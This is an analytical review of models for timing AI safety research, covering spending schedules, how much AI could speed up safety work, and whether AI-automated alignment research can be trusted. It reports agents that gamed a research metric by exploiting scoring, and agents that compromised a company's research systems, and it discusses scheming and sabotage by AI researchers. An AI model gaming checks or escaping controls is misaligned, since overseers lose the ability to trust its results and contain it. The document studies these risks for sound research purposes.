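Two numbers in the research equation have the most influence on when research should happen. The first is the exponent 0.3, which sets how quickly returns diminish within a year. Doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much research (2⁰·³ = 1.23). Spending one unit a year for ten years produces ten units of research, before any of it goes out of date, while spending all ten units in the last year produces only two. The exponent therefore favours a steady effort that starts now over a rushed one. It works like the exponent in the power formula for adding researchers, where Greenblatt's most pessimistic figure was 0.4.

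The model represents nearsightedness with a 3% decay rate, the share of existing research that stops being relevant each year, for example because AI developers switch to a different kind of system. A higher rate favours later work.

Cook's rate of 3% a year is low. Ord's tenfold discount, spread over the 30 years he expected to have, comes to between 7% and 8% a year. The 3% rate is also hard to reconcile with Cook's own estimate. He guessed that 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, but at 3% a year about 43% would be. The essay spreads the loss over 38 years, although 2050 was 28 years away.

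The importance of this parameter is easiest to see in a stripped-down version with a known deadline 30 years away, a fixed budget and no interest. If research decays at rate *d*, the best path has spending grow at a rate of *d*/(1 − 0.3) a year:

| | 3% decay | Ord's tenfold loss over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth rate of spending | 4.3% | 11% |
| Final rate of spending compared with the first | 3.6 times | 27 times |
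| Share of the budget spent in the first ten years | 20% | 8% |

Even someone who fully accepts Ord's discount should do some research from the start, because the first few units of research in any year are so productive. Uncertainty about the deadline would shift more of the budget to earlier years. Ord's 2014 advice was broadly similar, with a little research early and much more later.

Another parameter sets whether research gets cheaper or more expensive as it accumulates. It might get cheaper if early work splits the problem into parts that many people can tackle at once, and more expensive if progress depends increasingly on a few hard steps in sequence. Cook and Corlouer found that early spending rose in both cases. They expected this when research gets cheaper but not when it gets more expensive, and they left the second case for later work.

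### Why a simpler model spends more slowly

Michael Dickens built a smaller model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* and got much lower rates. In it, a group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing how much research is needed to make AGI safe. Everyone dies if the donors haven't funded enough by the time AGI arrives. Otherwise everyone survives, and the donors can spend their remaining money on other good things.

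With a median date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year in the decades around that date. If the median is a century away, the donors spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if it is only ten years away, they spend 5% a year for the first decade and less after that.

Different forecasts can't explain the gap, since Cook and Corlouer's medium case still has a rate of 10% with a 2050 median. Three other assumptions can:

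- Dickens's donors value leftover money, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about success. An earlier draft of Dickens's model also ignored leftovers, and its donors spent far more each decade, sometimes everything they had.
- Dickens's donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly. They pay no penalty for haste, so they lose much less by waiting.
- They choose only once a decade, which Dickens assumed to keep the calculation manageable. They can't respond to a deadline three years away any differently from one nine years away.

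The first assumption is reasonable for donors who also care about other causes, but it has little relevance to a researcher, who can't save her unused hours and enjoy them after AGI. The second is false for research, as Dickens acknowledges. His lower rates therefore give some donors a reason to hold money back, but they give researchers little reason to wait.

### Dividing people between growth and research

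People can't save labour, but they can use it to produce more labour. In *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, Sempere and Trammell (2021) set out to replace the effective altruism movement's intuitive way of deploying its money and people. In their model, a movement decides how much money to spend and how to divide its people between direct work and growing the movement. Sempere's fuller paper, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, works out a balanced growth path, on which money and people each settle into a steady rate of growth. Its graphs cover periods of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years.

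That is a sensible way to plan for a movement that expects to last, but it leaves out what matters most here, a date after which recruits are no longer useful. With a known deadline, a simple rule shows when to stop recruiting. Growth is better than direct work while

recruits added per person per year × years each recruit will have left to work > 1

The training staff in the first example each add 0.4 recruits per year, so they should continue while new recruits will have more than 2.5 years to work. A movement that grows by 20% a year should stop recruiting five years before the deadline. The rule assumes that researchers are equally productive however many there are. If returns diminish within a year, it is better to do some recruiting and some research throughout, and shift gradually towards research.

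Cook and Corlouer also built a second model that fits this choice better than their first. A community has a stock of capacity, including skills, people and trust, which grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. It can "crunch" by using up some of that capacity to produce work that helps immediately but loses about 39% of its value each year, such as applying safety ideas to current systems. In the early years, the community should crunch no more than about 3% of its capacity a year if the median AGI date is 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if it is 2030. In every case, the heaviest crunching comes after AGI's single most likely arrival date.

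The two models cover different kinds of work, which is why this looks like the opposite of their advice to spend quickly. The first covers research that stays useful for decades, and the second covers work that is mostly out of date within two years. A researcher deciding between them has to judge how long her results will stay useful. The first model fits a general method for testing whether a monitor works, while the second fits fixing a bad behavior in one current AI system.

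The second model also gives very little weight to AGI arriving in the next few years, because of the type of curve that Cook and Corlouer fitted to the forecasts. They say that giving those years more weight would raise the initial rate.

In a comment on his own post, Dickens tried a version of the model that favoured waiting even longer. He supposed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that capacity-building returned 20% a year and that the median AGI date was 2050. The best plan was then to do nothing but build capacity until 2050, and afterwards to put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. This plan gives up on the half of cases in which AGI comes before 2050. It can still be the best if a field that small would almost certainly fail in those cases anyway, but that depends on the guess of 1%. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly.

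People don't need a precise forecast to use these models. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. Someone nearly certain of the later forecast who switched to the earlier one, and changed their spending to match, raised their chance of success by about 40%, judged by the new forecast. Switching in the other direction raised it by about 20%. But moving from 40% to 60% confidence in either forecast changed the best schedule very little.

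### Safety progress before and after the system exists

All these models treat research as something that people do before AGI arrives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds a period in which a company has a capable enough system but hasn't yet deployed it. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people.) He assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls at a different rate in each phase. One of his eight scenarios looks like this:

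| Phase | Length | Fall in risk, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1: before the system exists | 5 years | 5% |
| 2a: first tests on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b: further work with its help | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c: the easier problems have run out | 5 years | 5% |
| 2d: fundamental research | no limit | 2% |

Phases 2a and 2b last 1.3 years in total and cut the risk by about 48%. At the Phase 1 rate, the same cut would take nearly 13 years. If the risk would be 50% without any of this work, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years and then launch. If the decision-maker can also speed up development, the best plan is to skip Phase 1 and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this combination of fast development and a pause before launch.

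Bostrom also tried a version in which nobody knows the initial risk but occasional safety tests give some evidence about it. A decision-maker who reacts to the tests does better than one who fixes the length of the pause in advance. In the scenario above, the average pause rises from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other scenarios, the tests justify launching sooner.

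The hurry in Bostrom's model comes from his person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average, but he assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by ending ageing. With each year of delay, some of them die before they can benefit. In the simplest version of the calculation, launching immediately raises their life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone is above 97%.

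The main criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it gives no weight to future generations. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, adds that the analysis leaves out most of what living people want, including a future for humanity, and never mentions their consent. A critic in the comments on the paper argued that its moral assumptions determine the answer in advance, because if only the lives of existing people matter, and only AI can greatly extend them, gambling on AI follows almost automatically. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete one, but that it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views. He had planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but set that aside.

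The criticism affects the length of the best pause more than it affects the pattern of safety progress. If waiting does less harm, the best pause is longer. In one of Bostrom's variations, as soon as the system exists, ordinary death rates fall to the level he expects after superintelligence, and people discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. The best pause in the scenario above then rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would have a similar reason to wait.

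A more important assumption for the timing of research is that the burst of progress in phases 2a and 2b would happen even without Phase 1. People may need years to develop the tests, tools and judgement that make the burst possible. Suppose that a company skips Phase 1 and, for lack of preparation, makes progress only at the Phase 1 rate during its pause. The risk then falls from 50% to about 47%, instead of to 26%. Bostrom chose the model's numbers to illustrate the view that the best research happens once the real system exists, so they aren't evidence for that view.

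### When AI speeds up the research

None of these models has a research multiplier that rises before the deadline and depends on what people did earlier. Cook and Corlouer's comes closest, with an optional "fire alarm" period when the funder knows that AGI is about half a year away. Existing research makes last-minute research cheaper, much as human understanding does in the multiplicative model of AI help. But they expected panic and secrecy to make money nearly useless for research by then, so they chose an exponent of 0.05, which means that doubling the spending produces only about 3.5% more research. They suggest that anyone who expects powerful AI assistants can set these returns high. This is a crude fix because it doesn't distinguish AI that does more work from AI that works faster.

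Even when returns were low, a fire alarm raised the funder's expected success by 36% or 56%, depending on its length. It also raised the optimal spending rate beforehand, so in this model expecting a final push was not a reason to save.

They say the model's biggest weakness is probably how it handles other people's research. In the model, the funder's own spending produces nearly all the research that counts. If AI companies will produce a great deal of safety research anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters.

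In recent models, AI does speed up research, but mostly not safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers during an 18-month takeoff. The takeoff starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan's illustrative 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

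In Gan's model, safety research accumulates knowledge that scales down all later danger, so earlier knowledge protects against more of it. Computing power is also worth less to customers while models are weaker. Gan therefore finds that the company should shift computing power from customers to safety research mostly near the start. In the main scenario, this shift cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

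The result holds unless safety research quickly becomes more productive. In the main scenario, capability research becomes ten times faster with the same computing power, but safety research doesn't become more productive. A month of safety research at the usual 5% share adds as much knowledge at the end as at the start. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also models safety knowledge as accumulating at a steady monthly rate.

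It wouldn't take much to change the answer. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Knowledge gained at month 15 is too late for only the first quarter, so it is worth three quarters as much as knowledge gained at the start. If AI had made safety research a third more productive by then, a month of it would be worth as much as a month at the start. If safety research had sped up as much as capability research, by a factor of about three, it would be worth more than twice as much. (This ignores what customers lose.)

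When to pause depends on the same assumption. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a plan in which the company puts all its computing power into safety for up to a year, while its AI is still relatively weak, before continuing towards stronger systems. Bostrom's pause comes after the strong system exists. Gan counts dangers that arise during development, which a late pause can't undo, while Bostrom assumes that research improves suddenly once the system can be studied. Gan also considers safety research that gets more productive over time, and notes that waiting for it leaves no protection against the earlier dangers.

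A short calculation shows how AI help would change a schedule like Cook and Corlouer's. Suppose a funder has a fixed research budget for ten years, with no interest or decay, and AI multiplies research by ten in the final year only. AI could do this by supplying ten times as many researchers for the same money, or by making each researcher ten times as fast. The table shows how much of the budget the funder should keep for the final year to get the most research on average. The power is the exponent on research labour, and "even chance" means a 50% chance that the deadline comes before the final year starts.

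| AI help in the final year | Power 0.3, year certain | Power 0.3, even chance | Power 0.7, year certain | Power 0.7, even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Ten times as many researchers | 23% | 10% | 96% | 70% |
| Researchers ten times as fast | 75% | 53% | over 99% | 96% |

With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, a tenfold increase in the number of researchers is a weak reason to save, and a 50% chance of missing the final year cancels it. With an exponent of 0.7, the funder should save most of the budget with or without that risk. Nobody has measured the exponent for safety research well enough to choose between these values, and it probably differs between running experiments and finding new concepts.

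Only money can be saved for later in this way. A researcher can't save her 2027 hours for 2029. If she expects 2029, the final year, to be very productive, she has a reason to spend 2027 making it more productive rather than doing nothing, for example by building a test that AI agents can use to measure their progress or by learning to supervise them.

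## How much AI safety labour there will be just before transformative AI

Someone who leaves work for a very productive final year is betting that AI will do a lot of safety research in it. How much it does depends on five things:

- How long crunch time lasts.
- How large the research multiplier is.
- What share of their AI labour companies give to safety.
- How much computing power safety researchers have for experiments.
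- How much of the benefit slow adoption wastes.

These factors multiply, so one low value can make the total small. A company with a research multiplier of 10 will still do little safety research if 99% of its AI labour goes to other projects.

### Greenblatt's six extra years

Greenblatt's estimate covers several of these factors. He imagined that within four years a company would build AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work, and estimated that earlier systems could add about six additional years of safety research before then.

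The arithmetic is roughly right. A year at a multiplier of 3 and a year at 10 produce 13 years of labour, 11 more than people would have done in those two years without AI. He assumed that half of this gain would be lost, which leaves 5.5 years, and rounded up. Safety researchers would then do nine or ten years of work over the full four years.

About 4.5 of the 5.5 extra years come from the tenfold year. Greenblatt pointed out that AI this capable may be dangerous, so the company would need good reason to think the AI wasn't sabotaging the research. He also thought safety work might be hard to speed up because its results are harder to check than those of capability research, which aims to make AI more powerful.

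His multipliers measure labour rather than research progress. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he defines a fivefold acceleration as being as useful to an AI company as having its employees work five times faster. He warns that research won't necessarily go five times faster, since it also needs computing power.

Estimates vary widely for how much faster people would have to work to double the overall rate of AI progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research (the safety organisation where Greenblatt is chief scientist), includes a guess of about five times faster. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, which Redwood took to mean working about 40 times faster.

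Greenblatt's six years would be much smaller under Redwood's guess that a fivefold speedup in labour doubles the rate of progress. If progress is proportional to the speed of labour raised to some power, that power is about 0.43. Tripling the speed of labour then makes progress 1.6 times faster, and a tenfold increase makes it 2.7 times faster. The two years would produce 4.3 years of progress instead of 13, which is 2.3 extra years, or a little over one after losing half.

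This lower figure applies if safety research needs computing power as much as AI research in general does. It probably needs less, since many safety experiments use small models and some conceptual work uses none. If Greenblatt's other assumptions are right, the gain is therefore between one and six years. Computing power may also become less of a limit over time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them.

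Greenblatt's two years may also be too long. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt said he expected AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and then to make four or five years of progress in one year. He expects AI that beats people at every job to follow that automation, probably within a year. The threefold and tenfold periods could begin before full automation, but most of the tenfold period might last only months.

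### What AI companies have measured so far

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects this and other figures that companies have published. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Claude wasn't working fully autonomously in any category Anthropic measured.

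Having 30,000 agents isn't the same as having 30,000 researchers. Anthropic has also said that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If the 30,000 includes waiting agents, only about 6,000 are working at a time.

OpenAI instead counts how long its agents run. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August. By November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 workdays means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, spread over agents working in parallel. The measure counts failed runs the same as successful runs of equal length.

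AI agents' success rates vary widely between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers results that OpenAI published in November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). In OpenAI's September figures, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

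METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself by tracking Anthropic's models on the company's own version of an index that combines benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

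METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Under Redwood's guess about how labour relates to progress, this corresponds to people working about four times faster, so the threefold year in Greenblatt's scenario may already have begun at Anthropic. But that conclusion depends on both guesses, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence for METR's, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative.

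Anthropic's own account was more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

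None of these figures measures safety research separately. Some of the speedup should carry over, since safety researchers also write code, fix broken experiments and monitor training runs. But METR's estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks. Much of safety research consists of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and which faster coding doesn't speed up.

### The share that goes to safety

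The public knows least about how much labour and computing power companies devote to safety. Pistillo and colleagues point out that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic allocates to safety, but that this check was dropped partway through the assessment. Gan's model of a company during takeoff assumes a usual safety share of 5%, a number chosen for convenience rather than measured.

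The share of a company's work that counts as safety would also be hard to define. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Securing research computers against the company's own AI agents is safety work, but people may learn nothing from it about how to align the next model. Two companies doing similar work could therefore report safety shares of 5% and 20%.

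OpenAI's response to its agents' escape in July 2026 shows that a company can redirect computing power within days when safety becomes urgent. After finding that agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down part of its training infrastructure and then restored it with tighter restrictions. From 20 July to 6 August, it used most of the reinforcement-learning computation for its Astra class of models to test safety and security improvements.

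Restricting a model can also redirect computing power to other work. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of what this freed, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI concluded that computing power under new controls will naturally go to other research. Slowing work on the most dangerous model therefore doesn't produce more safety research unless somebody reserves the freed chips for it.

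Reserving a company's AI agents for safety research, even briefly, could matter a great deal. One month with all of the agents working on safety would provide as much safety labour as 20 months with 5% of them doing so. But such a month is most useful when the agents are most capable, which is also when the company loses the most by giving up a month of capability research.

### Which research AI speeds up first

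Even a large share of AI labour won't help safety much if AI is slow to become useful for safety research. Jan Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before most areas of safety research do. It predicts the order of these speedups but not their dates.

Wehner compared five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research. The safety areas were interpretability, alignment theory, tests for dangerous abilities, scalable oversight (helping people judge work they couldn't check alone) and AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned system can do). The capability areas included better training methods, generating training data, and the software that lets a model act as an agent. He rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with a higher score meaning that AI can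 speed up the area more easily. He then averaged his ratings with those of three chatbots, giving his own more weight.

The table shows the average of his final ratings for each group, with the factors in order of the weight he gave them.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Short of labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
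| Engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little danger from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Clear feedback helps capability research about as much as the need for computing power holds it back. Without the feedback factor, the averages would be 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities, too close to support any forecast. The order could therefore change if people found better ways to measure success in safety research.

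The scores for individual areas of safety and capabilities research also overlap, which the averages don't show. Tests for dangerous abilities score 5.93 and AI control scores 5.78, both higher than the 5.37 for improving the algorithms used in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model), which needs a lot of computing power. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04, because progress on it is so hard to judge, even though it gets a perfect 10 for needing labour rather than chips.

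Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and describes it as very uncertain. The scores don't measure how long the gap will last, so a difference of 1.24 points could mean a gap of one month or of two years. He notes that a general improvement in AI might speed up nearly everything at once. His model also leaves out how well each kind of research can be divided among many workers, and how much of it has to wait for people.

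Greenblatt's reasons for expecting AI to become good at capability research support the forecast's claim about feedback. He told Patel that companies can train models on many small versions of this research, such as making a little language model reach a certain score faster. A researcher who wants to double the speed of training can see when she is halfway there, and separate improvements usually add up. There is no such score for finding out whether a model is secretly misaligned. A researcher can plant a misaligned goal in a small model and check whether her method finds it, but the method may still fail on the model she is worried about.

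Readers raised several objections to Wehner's forecast. One reader thought he had given too much weight to scheming (an AI secretly working against its developers), because AI at this level may well not scheme. Wehner halved that weight and found that even removing scheming entirely didn't change his conclusion.

The same reader argued that capability improvements will take longer to test as AI gets more capable. If a model can do most week-long tasks, researchers need even longer tasks to tell whether a new version is better. They could look for a quicker substitute, as they did for pre-training, where they measure how well a model predicts text. Many safety experiments, though, should still work with tasks that take minutes or hours. This is a good reason to doubt that the gap will keep growing, but it applies mostly to AI more capable than today's.

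Another reader, Ben West, pointed out that some research benefits from large amounts of mediocre work. Researchers in AI control can use thousands of examples of an AI hiding a flaw in code, even if the tricks would fool only amateurs. A thousand mediocre ideas for improving pre-training would be much less useful. Wehner agreed that this favours AI control and data generation, and probably tests for dangerous abilities too.

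Another objection was that Wehner underestimates the need for insight in capability research. The transformer, for example, was a new idea rather than a series of small improvements. Wehner accepted that his forecast would be much less relevant if transformative AI depends on another such idea.

### When capability research speeds up too

Knowing how much AI speeds up safety research is of little use without knowing how much it speeds up capabilities research. Suppose that transformative AI is three years away at the present rate of progress, and AI then makes capabilities research three times faster, so that transformative AI is only one year away. If safety research also goes three times faster, people complete three years' worth of it in that year, the same amount as they would have without AI. If it goes only one and a half times faster, they complete half as much. AI help increases the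 total only if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities research, or if somebody delays transformative AI.

Greenblatt's six years are consistent with this, because he measured them within a fixed four-year period that already accounts for any faster capability progress. But they are extra only compared with four years in which safety researchers have no AI help, not compared with a world where nobody uses AI to build AI and the deadline comes later.

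*AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes the problem in terms of a safety tax, the investment in safety needed to stay safe as AI becomes more powerful. The tax goes up if AI automates capability research sooner and down if it automates safety research sooner.

Suppose a company puts 5% of its labour into safety and 95% into capabilities, and that this has been enough. AI then makes each hour of capability research ten times as productive and each hour of safety research three times as productive. To keep the same balance between safety and capability progress, the company would have to raise safety's share to about 15%. A competitor that stayed at 5% would advance its capabilities faster.

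Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. AI about as capable as people would find it hard to build up independent power, especially inside a company that was watching for it. By the time AI is vastly more capable than people, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of how to align it. Between these stages, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and still poor at others, so capabilities could get furthest ahead of safety. Safety could also get ahead during this period, but he thinks capabilities are more likely to, because it is easier to design good measures of success for capabilities research.

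If Cotton-Barratt is right, a large amount of AI safety labour could arrive just after people need it most. He expects the advantage of having simple measures to disappear once AI understands safety well enough to judge the work itself. A company would have to avoid disaster until then, perhaps by agreeing with its rivals to accept a higher tax. He also warns against neglecting the first human-level systems just because later ones are more dangerous, since the first systems will arrive sooner and work on them can't be left until later.

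### From 50 researcher-years to 20,000

The factors can be combined in a rough formula:

extra safety research = years of crunch time × researchers × (multiplier − 1) × safety's share × what computing limits leave × what adoption delays leave

The table applies the calculation to 10,000 researchers at the leading AI companies. All the inputs are illustrative guesses, though the lengths of crunch time and the multipliers are close to those Cotra and Greenblatt discuss. Subtracting one from the multiplier leaves only the work that AI adds.

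| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of crunch time | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Research multiplier | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Share of AI labour for safety | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Left after computing limits | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Left after adoption delays | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Effective researcher-years added | 50 | 600 | 21,600 |

About 600 people did technical safety work in 2025. The low case adds as much research as they would do in a month, the middle case a year's worth, and the high case 36 years' worth. Someone who postpones a project until crunch time would therefore have far more research labour to draw on in the high case than in the low case.

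The high total is 432 times the low one, which exaggerates the uncertainty, because the five factors are unlikely to be all low or all high together. If each factor independently has an 80% chance of lying between its low and high values, and its logarithm follows a bell curve, the 80% range for the total is roughly 125 to 2,900 researcher-years around the middle case, a ratio of only about 23. But the factors probably aren't independent. A company in a desperate race would be likely to have a short crunch time, a low share for safety and little patience for careful adoption, so very low totals are more plausible than they would be if the factors were independent.

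Safety's share accounts for more of the range than any other factor, because it varies tenfold between the low and high cases. A company's leaders can also change it more easily than any other factor. Raising the share from 5% to 20% in the middle case adds 1,800 researcher-years, while doubling the length of crunch time adds 600.

The formula assumes a company can move AI labour freely from one project to another. If AI instead multiplies the output of people who understand the subject, moving thousands of agents to safety research would achieve little without enough safety researchers to direct them.

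The number of human safety researchers may also grow substantially. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has pointed out that a gradual takeoff would bring many more people into the field as well as more AI labour. If the technical safety field keeps growing by about 26% a year, as it did from 2022 to 2025, it will have roughly 1,900 people in 2030. Without AI help, they would do three times as much research in a year as AI adds in the middle case.

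A visible danger could attract people much faster than that, including capability researchers who already know how to run experiments on large models. If 5% of the 10,000 researchers in the example switched to safety for a year, they would add 500 researcher-years, not counting any help from AI. That is nearly as much as AI adds in the middle case. But the takeoff would have to be slow enough for them to notice the danger, change jobs and learn which problems matter. If crunch time lasted six months, most of the useful people would be those already working on safety when it began.

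## Whether AI systems can do safety research that people can trust

AI labour will make AI safer only if the research it produces is right, or if people can find the mistakes before they rely on it. People who want to leave safety work for crunch time often plan to build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and then use it to work out how to align a superintelligence.

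In 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, called such an AI a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. OpenAI adopted the plan the next year. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever gave itself four years to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI researcher and use it to help solve alignment for superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, but Leike continued working on the idea at Anthropic.

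The plan goes roughly like this:

1. People align an AI that is about as good at alignment research as top experts.
2. Many copies of it, working faster than people, find out how to align a slightly more capable successor.
3. If the evidence that the successor is safe looks good enough, it takes over much of the research.
4. The process repeats, with each generation helping to align the next.

### Building the researcher first

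In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that automating alignment research is a better plan than trying to align superintelligence with human labour alone. An AI that does research at the level of top experts should be no harder to align than a superintelligence, so anyone who could align a superintelligence could align the AI researcher first and then have its help. People might also be able to build the AI researcher even if they couldn't align a superintelligence themselves.

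The plan also relies on ideas being easier to check than to invent. Leike found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a promising one, so he wondered how good the best of a million AI-generated ideas might be. He added that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they won't adopt good proposals from other people either.

Carlsmith points out that people usually have good reason to think a human colleague was trying to get her research right, but they have less evidence of this kind about an AI. People rely on such evidence as well as on what the researcher wrote, so the same result may need closer checking when an AI produced it.

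He thinks the plan has a real chance of working if three conditions hold:

- People can judge the AI's research well enough, including the parts that they can't test with an experiment or a proof.
- The AI doesn't deliberately sabotage the research or hold back its best work, or people can get good research out of it anyway.
- People give the work enough time, data, computing power and staff.

Some kinds of research are harder to judge than others. Sometimes people only have to check whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, such as biology, they run experiments, test predictions and mostly come to agree. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and some work on alignment strategy, they can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, and would use the automated research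 to develop better ways of judging conceptual research.

Anthropic's two main tests of the idea gave the AI a number to raise.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to teach it. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI that knows more than they do. In the main task, the weak model labelled the better reply in pairs of chat replies, often wrongly. The strong model had to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes.

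The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the strong model, the student, achieves when it learns from correct labels. A result of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches the best score despite the teacher's mistakes. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best score is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap.

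Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents then recovered 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. In the example, recovering 0.23 of the gap gives a student that is right 64.6% of the time, and recovering 0.97 gives one that is right 79.4% of the time.

The comparison favors the agents, because two people working eight-hour days for a week have about 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents had, and these two were adjusting old methods. The agents could also submit any number of answers for scoring, so they could fit their methods to the test. Still, a large improvement on a real research problem for $18,000 is impressive, and most of it carried over to one new kind of data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the experiment, reports that the best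 method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but left the student worse than its teacher on code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It raised the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full account identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so Wen and colleagues may never have tested the record-setting method at this scale. They suspect they drew out the large model's own judgements too crudely for the method to work. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them.

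The agents gamed the measure in several ways. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the model choose that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to assess to see whether it worked. Agents also found correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they hadn't predicted any of the tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours.

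### Ten failures with public tests

Chen and colleagues built agents for the more practical job of training bad behaviour out of a model. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to work on each of ten failures, including sycophancy (going along with a user's false belief). Each training method could run for about half an hour on a small model of two to seven billion parameters.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's behaviour and perfect behaviour a method closed. It combined results from three to five benchmarks, and a method that failed to improve on even one scored zero overall. This made it harder to succeed by fitting a single test. Agents that trained against only one benchmark didn't find methods that worked elsewhere.

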